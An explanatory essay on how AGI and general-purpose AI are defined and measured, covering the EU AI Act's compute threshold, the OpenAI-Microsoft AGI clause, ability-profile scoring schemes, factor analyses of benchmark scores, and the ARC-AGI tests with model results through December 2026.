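- **G.1, single speciality:** The system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones. AlphaGo is at this degree.
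- **G.2, task domain mastery:** It masters a set of related tasks with a common structure. Their example is a Waymo self-driving car.
- **G.3, multiple task domain mastery:** It works successfully in domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both here.
- **G.4, majority task domain mastery:** It works successfully in most domains of human cognitive work.
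- **G.5, fully general:** It can do every human cognitive task.

The extra degrees separate systems that share a column in the grid. Morris and colleagues would class a fully self-driving car as narrow, like AlphaGo, even though driving combines route planning, obstacle avoidance and traffic rules. The difference between G.2 and G.3 matters for regulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a specialised system can do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to affect many sectors at once, whereas a general system may spread problems from one sector to another.

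They also score each system on its autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and how much it can affect its environment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assessed with tools such as browser control, scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on all three but has the same degree of generality. In their view, tools and stronger reasoning let Claude do longer and more consequential work without widening the range of tasks it can do.

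The five degrees leave the problem of performance level unsolved, because each one requires mastery or success and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no threshold for either. GPT-2 could attempt summaries and translations but did them badly, so it has no obvious place on the scale. Astra could be at G.3 or G.4, depending on how much success a domain requires.

Their objection also applies only to the table, which reduces generality to two columns. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, and that range can be larger or smaller. Todd accepts that any cut-off on a continuous scale is arbitrary, but defends the human level as a natural one, because a system with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while a system that can do almost everything they can do could work independently.

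Genewein and colleagues use a continuous theoretical measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which needs no boundary between narrow and general systems. It averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle run, giving more weight to simpler tasks. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, and it includes a vast number of tasks that no one would want done. Restricting it to useful tasks would again require choosing a list of tasks.

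### The European Union's general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act regulates broad models without using the term AGI. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and that other developers can build into a variety of applications. The definition applies regardless of how a company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

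The Act sets no percentile for "competently." The chatbots of 2023 were below DeepMind's Competent level on most tasks, but they would very probably meet the Act's definition because they did many different things well enough to be useful.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies an "indicative criterion" for judging whether a model is general enough. The Commission published them on 18 July, about two weeks before the obligations took effect. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these kinds of output are flexible enough to serve a wide range of tasks.

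Developers can estimate the number of operations with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the network's weights. To make a prediction, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

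6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is about seven times the threshold, although 8 billion parameters is small for a current language model. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, would also exceed the threshold, at 3.2 × 10²³.

The trade publication PPC Land reports that the threshold is roughly the amount of computing needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By the rule of thumb, training such a model on about 17 trillion tokens would take 10²³ operations. The Commission's experts had analysed eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that an earlier draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²². In mid-2025 The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified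 at least 201 models above the 10²³ threshold and another 126 that might be.

The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. Freshfields, another law firm, gives speech transcription and image upscaling (increasing a picture's resolution) as examples of tasks too narrow to qualify. A transcription model that exceeds the threshold and produces text may appear to meet the criterion, but it would stay outside the category because it does only one thing. A model below the threshold can still count if it is general enough and does a wide range of tasks competently.

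GPT-6 Astra meets the Act's definition whatever its training compute, because it writes text, programs and mathematical proofs and can operate a computer. AlphaFold would not meet it, however much compute its training took. The Act does not address whether Astra is AGI, because none of its obligations depend on that.

### Intended use, capability and compute

The Act defines these models by capability and uses compute as a proxy for it. Its rules for high-risk applications, like much other regulation, classify systems by intended use instead, and each method misclassifies some cases.

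Intended use is easy to establish because the developer states it, but classifying by intended use mislabels a broad model that a company sells for one job. A language model marketed as a recipe assistant has a narrow intended use, yet it could still draft a contract for a user who found a way around the company's instructions. The Act's definition covers this case because it applies regardless of how the company markets the model.

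Buyers and regulators usually want to know what a model can do, but tests can underestimate it. For example, testers who gave GPT-3 only instructions would have missed most of its ability at word puzzles, because that ability depended on examples in the prompt.

Tests can also overestimate what people will get from a system. Morris and colleagues rate OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people. But they think it may be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

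Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is nothing to test. But a model trained for one task can use as much compute as a model trained for thousands, which is why the Commission needs an exception for large transcription models. A compute threshold also misses small, efficiently trained models. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, abilities that required 10²³ operations in July 2025 would require 3.3 × 10²² a year later and 1.1 × 10²² after two years, close to the threshold in the Commission's draft. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of general models. Compute works as a first filter if someone can overrule it, but it would make a poor definition.

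### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement through OpenAI's website from July 2019, when the companies announced their partnership.

This gave the companies opposite interests in the definition, since OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft could keep its rights until AGI was officially declared. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" did not specify which jobs to count or how to measure performance in them. OpenAI's board was to decide whether AGI had been reached, and from October 2025 the agreement also required an independent panel of experts to verify that decision. The panel could resolve disputes about the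 evidence, but it would still need a definition to apply.

The clause ended in April 2026, when the companies replaced its disputed threshold with fixed dates. The Decoder reports that Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. OpenAI can also sell its products through any cloud provider. In September, a journalist asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement. According to Huxiu, he described AGI as more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

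### Whether "general purpose" is a marketing term

Some critics regard "general purpose" as a marketing term. The phrase implies that a product will do whatever a buyer needs, although nobody has tested it on most of what buyers will try. It also lets a seller avoid naming a purpose, which makes it harder to show that the product has failed.

One reply is that the European category depends on the range of tasks a model can perform, however the seller markets it. Advertising a transcription model as general does not bring it into the category. A company may well prefer to avoid the category, which brings legal obligations, but it cannot do so by selling a broad model for one job. The term also describes a real difference in breadth, such as the one between a spam filter and GPT-2.

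The critics have a stronger case on performance. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records learns almost nothing about the model's accuracy from the words "general purpose", and not much from a legal classification either. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the level a model reaches on each kind of task. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks to any AGI benchmark, which would make it harder for a developer to pick only the tasks its model does well.

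## Comparing abilities with human abilities, and testing for a common factor

Anyone who classifies a model by its range of tasks has to choose which tasks to count. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they designed intelligence tests, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their methods. One is to divide human cognition into separate abilities and score a model on each. The other is to check, across many models and many tests, whether models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others, as people do.

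### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory, which puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues score systems out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities.

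| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | stating the goals of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | planning a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
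| Long-term memory storage | recalling a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | finding the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing a recording | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copying a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 (2023) scored zero on four of the ten abilities. GPT-5 (2025) scored above zero on all of them except long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information after a conversation ends. That zero is expected, since the model's weights don't change during use. GPT-5 also had gaps that the ten totals don't show. It earned none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, and none for visual reasoning or for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

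Developers can work around missing storage by putting whole codebases or long histories into the prompt, and around unreliable recall by connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. Very long prompts, for example, take a lot of computation and do not scale to work that needs weeks of accumulated context. The workarounds also make it harder to separate the model's abilities from the system's. If a harness saves notes, the system may recall yesterday's story although the model's weights have not changed, and a grader has to decide whether that deserves points for storage.

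The framework specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available and may reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. They also concede that 100 points represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. A real well-educated adult might therefore score below 100, but the paper includes no human results to show how far below.

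In August 2026 the framework's official page from Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 points are the score of GPT-5, a 2025 model, and not of GPT-6 Astra. Huxiu reported that Astra could not carry its invented notation over to later tasks, which suggests that storage is still a weakness. With a zero for storage, Astra could score at most 90 in total.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

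Adding up ten scores out of 10 gives the same number as the arithmetic mean of ten percentages. A system with nine abilities at 100 per cent and one at zero has an arithmetic mean of 90. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero. Choosing between the two means requires deciding whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

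Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it usually cannot, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs durable storage. Fourati puts both rules into one formula, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores and p sets how far a strength can offset a weakness:

mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The generalized mean with exponent p equals the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest single score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58, one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' total. The score drops to 50 at p = 0.5, to 16 at p = 0, and to zero at p = −0.5. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

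GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing every zero with one millionth before multiplying. Replacing zeros with one thousandth instead would give about 31. Under Fourati's method, a system with nine perfect scores and a zero would get 25. The test results provide no basis for choosing the replacement value, so the 16 has little meaning, and the averaged score of 24 depends on the same choice.

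The geometric mean also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning, but the geometric mean of the five parts of that ability is about 5 per cent, because it scored zero on one part, the sorting-rule test. A longer list of narrower abilities will tend to contain more zeros, and each would lower the mean.

Whether a zero should count so heavily depends on the task. An assistant that forgets each day's instructions cannot take over a month-long project, however well it reasons. But a deaf mathematician would score zero for auditory processing, and a rule that gives such a person no general intelligence is clearly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the arithmetic mean but warn that a system with a total score of 90 and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

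### DeepMind's ten faculties

DeepMind's March 2026 plan, by Burnell and colleagues, also divides cognition into ten faculties, but they are not the same ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues list learning and attention separately, while Hendrycks and colleagues have separate categories for mathematics and speed. Both teams started from research on human cognition, so the differences suggest that any such list is partly a matter of choice. Burnell and colleagues call theirs a starting point and expect that some human faculties will turn out not to matter for machines.

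They propose testing a system in three stages:

1. **Assessment.** Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The questions stay private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party checks the tasks and results.
2. **Human baseline.** A large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools.
3. **Profile.** Testers work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

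The adults should represent the general population, except that they all have at least an upper secondary education. This standard is easier to meet than the one in the Levels of AGI grid, which uses skilled adults.

Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten percentiles into a total, but they regard a system below the human median on even one faculty as having significant weaknesses, because they hypothesize that it would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that researchers still have to test the hypothesis for each faculty. Their interpretation of a profile therefore depends heavily on its lowest percentile, which is close to the strict end of Fourati's formula, where only the lowest score counts.

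They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. A note-taking harness would therefore count towards memory. But if a system can search the internet, a question about a historical event no longer measures what the system remembers.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three invented systems, so there are no results yet for any real model. When DeepMind released the plan, they also announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where they found the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

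Both schemes assume that the abilities psychologists distinguish in people are also sensible divisions for machines. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll abilities come from patterns in people's test scores, such as the tendency of people who do well on one memory test to do well on another. Testing whether models' scores follow similar patterns requires scores from many models.

### Whether benchmark scores rise and fall together

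In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests is positively correlated, the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, g, explained it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same analysis to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Across eight benchmarks, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 and averaging 0.82.

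Krakauer then uses principal component analysis to find out how much of the variation a single number can capture. The method first rescales each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that spreads the models out as widely as possible. This sum is the first principal component. Its share of the total variance is easiest to calculate when every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r:

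share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For five unrelated benchmarks, r is 0 and the share is 20 per cent. If r is 0.875 for every pair, the share is 90 per cent. Krakauer found that same share for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He reports that the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent in people.

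Other researchers have found the same pattern in larger samples. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models and found that a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4 per cent for recent frontier models, and found no second component larger than random data would produce.

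These percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers used different benchmarks and methods. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that factor analysis, which Ilić and Gignac used, accounts for errors specific to one benchmark, such as those caused by a confusing answer format. Principal component analysis does not separate out such errors, so they affect its estimates of ability.

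All four analyses nevertheless found that language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they thought their benchmarks were more alike than the tests psychologists give people, which could have inflated the 66 per cent, and because they expected true AGI to be evident in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly concludes from its high figure that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing.

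### Whether the common factor is weakening

Krakauer also grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each group, using four of the benchmarks. The first component's share was 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80 per cent for the next six months. It fell to 64 per cent for models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models for long chains of reasoning. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

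The 64 per cent comes from only four models, which is too few to support that conclusion. With four models, the first component's share cannot be less than a third, and even unrelated random numbers would typically produce a share of roughly 60 per cent. Krakauer calls the results from such small samples provisional. When he added the models one by one to a single sample, the share on the same four benchmarks stayed above 90 per cent.

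The benchmarks could also have caused the fall. Once most new models score above 90 per cent on a test, the differences between them are small and partly due to chance, so the test's correlations with other tests weaken. Krakauer notes that several of the benchmarks were becoming less useful for telling models apart for this reason.

His other evidence for specialisation is that, once the first component is removed, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks have negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is an arithmetical effect. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so after its removal each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model with above-average remaining scores on some benchmarks must therefore have below-average ones on others, and with five benchmarks the average correlation must be close to −0.25 regardless of the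 models' abilities.

Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53). This suggests that narrower groups of skills exist beneath the general factor, as they do in people, though 19 models is a small sample for identifying them.

### Other explanations of the common factor

A strong first component shows that scores vary together but not why they do. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g (a statistical pattern) from psychological g (a single capacity that causes the pattern). Several explanations of the pattern in language models don't require such a capacity.

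One possible reason for a common factor in models' scores is that developers keep improving everything at once. If scores on two unrelated abilities each rise by 10 points a year over four years, and individual models differ from the trend by about 5 points, independently for each ability, the scores will still have a correlation of 0.84, because early models are poor at both and late models are good at both. Krakauer tested this explanation by subtracting the straight-line trend from each benchmark, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The trend therefore explains part of the pattern, but most of it remains.

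Subtracting the trend does not remove differences between models released at the same time. A company with a large budget can buy more computing, data and practice in every subject, and its model will tend to beat a cheaper one on every benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence, including Ilić and Gignac's, that models' abilities closely follow the amount of computing used in pretraining. This evidence is equally compatible with one common ability that improves with computing and with many separate abilities that all improve with it.

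Developers also train on overlapping web text and work to raise their models' scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Two models trained on a broad range of web text will both answer some history and chemistry questions correctly, whether or not learning one subject helps with the other.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered a more general alternative to Spearman's theory in 1916. In his model, the mind contains a very large number of small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Any two tests will share some skills, so their scores will be positively correlated even though there is no general ability. If each test uses 80 per cent of the skills, the correlation will be about 0.8, which is close to Krakauer's average. Language models could therefore show the same positive manifold whether they are accumulations of piecemeal improvements, as Ng describes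 them, or have a single powerful ability to reason.

The analysis also cannot measure a model's breadth, because it works on differences between models and an ability that every model lacks produces none. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so among models like these a storage test would not correlate with any other test, and the analysis would have to leave it out. The first component could therefore explain 100 per cent of the variance among models that all had the same serious gap.

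### The uneven profile

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and contrast it with the "strange intelligence" they expect of AI. A strange intelligence may be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others, and even within one field it may combine remarkable insight with errors that few people would make. They see no reason for a machine to reproduce the human pattern, because its design and training differ so much from human biology and upbringing.

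They mainly criticise the assumption that AI progresses along a line from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider had already criticised this assumption. She describes current chatbots as "savant systems", which far surpass people in some skills but have deficits that ordinary adults do not. The assumption leads people to expect a machine roughly like a person before one that surpasses people at nearly everything. Schneider warns that this expectation could leave them unprepared, because a system could become very powerful without ever having a human-like mix of abilities.

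Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the line exists. They argue that any weighting of abilities is arbitrary, so one plausible set of weights may put a system above people while another puts it below. They also consider the human standard arbitrary, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, and people are poor at mental arithmetic and hold very little in working memory.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw two conclusions about testing. The first is that a bizarre failure does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. Critics of image classifiers often point to pictures that the software mislabels after changes too small for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments indicating that classifiers respond consistently to features in these pictures that people cannot see. They compare such errors with optical illusions, which nobody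 takes as proof that people are unintelligent.

Chatbots can beat the average person on IQ tests. These tests are useful in people because the scores correlate with other abilities, but the same score from a chatbot does not show that it has those abilities.

The argument about failures is convincing for a single error, but it doesn't establish how many failures, or what kinds, would count against a system's generality. Without some limit, a defender could excuse any failure as merely strange. Failure at a task also matters to anyone who needs that task done, whatever it implies about general intelligence.

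Melanie Mitchell describes a similar unevenness in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). She writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, but a model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. Every model in the study did substantially worse on problems with such details added.

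Mitchell also explains that human tests can mislead when machines take them, because test designers assume that the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems. The same problem affects Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, which adapts psychologists' tests for people. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions and to try similar new ones.

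Mitchell's claim that one skill does not predict another is compatible with the factor analyses, which found stronger correlations in models than in people. The analyses compare average scores across many models, while Mitchell is describing what happens within one model. Suppose three models solve 60, 75 and 90 per cent of a set of word problems, and 40, 55 and 70 per cent once someone adds irrelevant details. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet each model now fails at least a fifth of the problems it had solved. A person who could solve the originals would seldom make such errors.

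Her examples involve models older than those of late 2026, so the error rates may no longer apply. GPT-6 Astra's scores are still uneven. The AGI Society lists 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, against 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But some of that spread may arise because some benchmarks are harder than others. Measuring how uneven a model is relative to people requires the kind of human baseline that Burnell and colleagues propose.

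### The case for a single scale

The best argument for a single scale is that the choice of weights matters little when scores are highly correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that two equally reasonable sets of weights can give very different results. But if two people each build an index by averaging five benchmarks, with none in common, and every pair among the ten has a correlation of 0.82, the average in Krakauer's data, the two indexes will have a correlation of 0.96. They will rank most models in nearly the same order. Psychologists have found similarly high correlations in people, above 0.95, between general factors from independently designed sets of tests.

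A single scale is also useful for following progress. Krakauer rescaled the first component so that the weakest of his 19 models, Meta's Llama 2, scored 0 and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 100. GPT-4 scored 58 and its successor GPT-4o scored 86. These scores can be an accurate summary whether or not Thomson or Spearman was right about the cause of the correlations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion about successes also needs qualifying, because among language models a high score on one benchmark is fairly good evidence of high scores on similar ones, although it is weak evidence about abilities the benchmarks do not cover.

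The argument has limits even among benchmarks. In Krakauer's data, scores on one programming test and a harder test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04. *One Capability or Many?* states in its full title that structural and predictive tests give conflicting results for economic benchmarks, so even when one factor dominates, a score may not predict what its users want to know.

The argument is even weaker for comparing models with people, or language models with other kinds of AI, because the high correlations come from samples of only language models. A chess engine would score close to zero on all five of Krakauer's benchmarks, so his scale would place it below Llama 2 and would not measure its one superhuman ability. A person who took the same tests might score below GPT-4 on general knowledge but remember the questions a week later, an ability that none of the five benchmarks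 measures.

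## Measuring how fast a system learns an unfamiliar task

Benchmark scores and ability profiles measure what a system can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can use enough training data or hand-written knowledge to raise a system's performance on a fixed task without making it better at handling something new. Someone who matched AlphaZero at chess after a few thousand games, instead of the millions it needed, would have the same skill but be a far more efficient learner.

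### Chollet's definition

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, still uses the 2019 definition. It treats intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill gained × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

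Generalisation difficulty increases as the test becomes less like the practice. Suppose two systems become equally good at the same task, but one needed 10 units of prior knowledge and experience and the other needed 1,000. By this measure, the first shows 100 times as much intelligence on that task.

Chollet's full formula also weights the tasks and accounts for different courses of practice. It measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. No method can find that program in every case, so practical tests can only approximate the score.

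*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet's definition also gives little credit for skills that took a lot of practice, although those may be all a user needs. It is most useful for judging how a system will cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for, and a system with an open-ended range of uses will meet many of those.

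### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, so knowing a lot of facts should not help.

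ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that took people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of this improvement may have come from more training data, in the way Chollet described. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. ARC Prize concluded that the training data probably contained many ARC puzzles. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train it on the solutions that a program confirms. Such training can raise scores even on secret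 test puzzles if they closely resemble the public ones.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the foundation's competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the objects are or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. In one game, a key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a small pattern in the corner. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player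 has learned with new rules.

### The human baseline and the scoring rule

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public, not selected for any special skill, to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games is based on this rule, and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

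For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score on a level is:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. A model earns only slight extra credit for beating the baseline, which cannot make up for unfinished levels. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that completed the first three at the human pace and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

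The scoring counts actions because each one gives the player a little more experience of the game, so the total roughly measures how much experience the player needed. Counting actions also penalises a program that finds the solution by trying everything, and it lets people and machines be compared directly, which would be hard with computing time.

Failed levels score zero, so the average person scores well below 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A model that scores 100 per cent is as efficient as the typical successful player on every level, so it does much better than the typical participant.

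An action count covers only part of Chollet's definition. It measures experience inside the game and leaves out pretraining, any practice on similar games and the thinking between moves. GPT-6 Astra used moves efficiently, but its best run in September cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### The scores from March to December 2026

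At the launch in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the next two models to find out why they did badly. Often a model noticed what a control did but could not turn this into a plan. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had seen the container turn by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout.

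Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. In another game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into matching places. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest figures, which the foundation released on 4 December. The table gives each model's best score with ARC Prize's standard harness and, where available, with an adapter that uses the developer's own memory features.

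| Date | Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had given a slightly lower figure of 79 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November. With either figure, Fable 5.2 has the highest score using the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

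With the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, a very large improvement for two months. The widely repeated comparison between Sol's 7.8 per cent and Astra's 99.9 per cent is misleading because the two models used different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) points out for TNW in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

### Whether the score belongs to the model

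The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes in its visible replies. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and summarises older material, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

This memory affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent at the "none" reasoning setting and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. If the "none" setting leaves little private reasoning to preserve, most of the gain there must come from compaction, though ARC Prize's table does not separate the effects of the two features.

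There is a good argument for crediting the model, because its weights were the same in both tests and the adapter contains no information about the games. OpenAI says that the two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a test that erases a model's reasoning after each move gives it a handicap they did not have.

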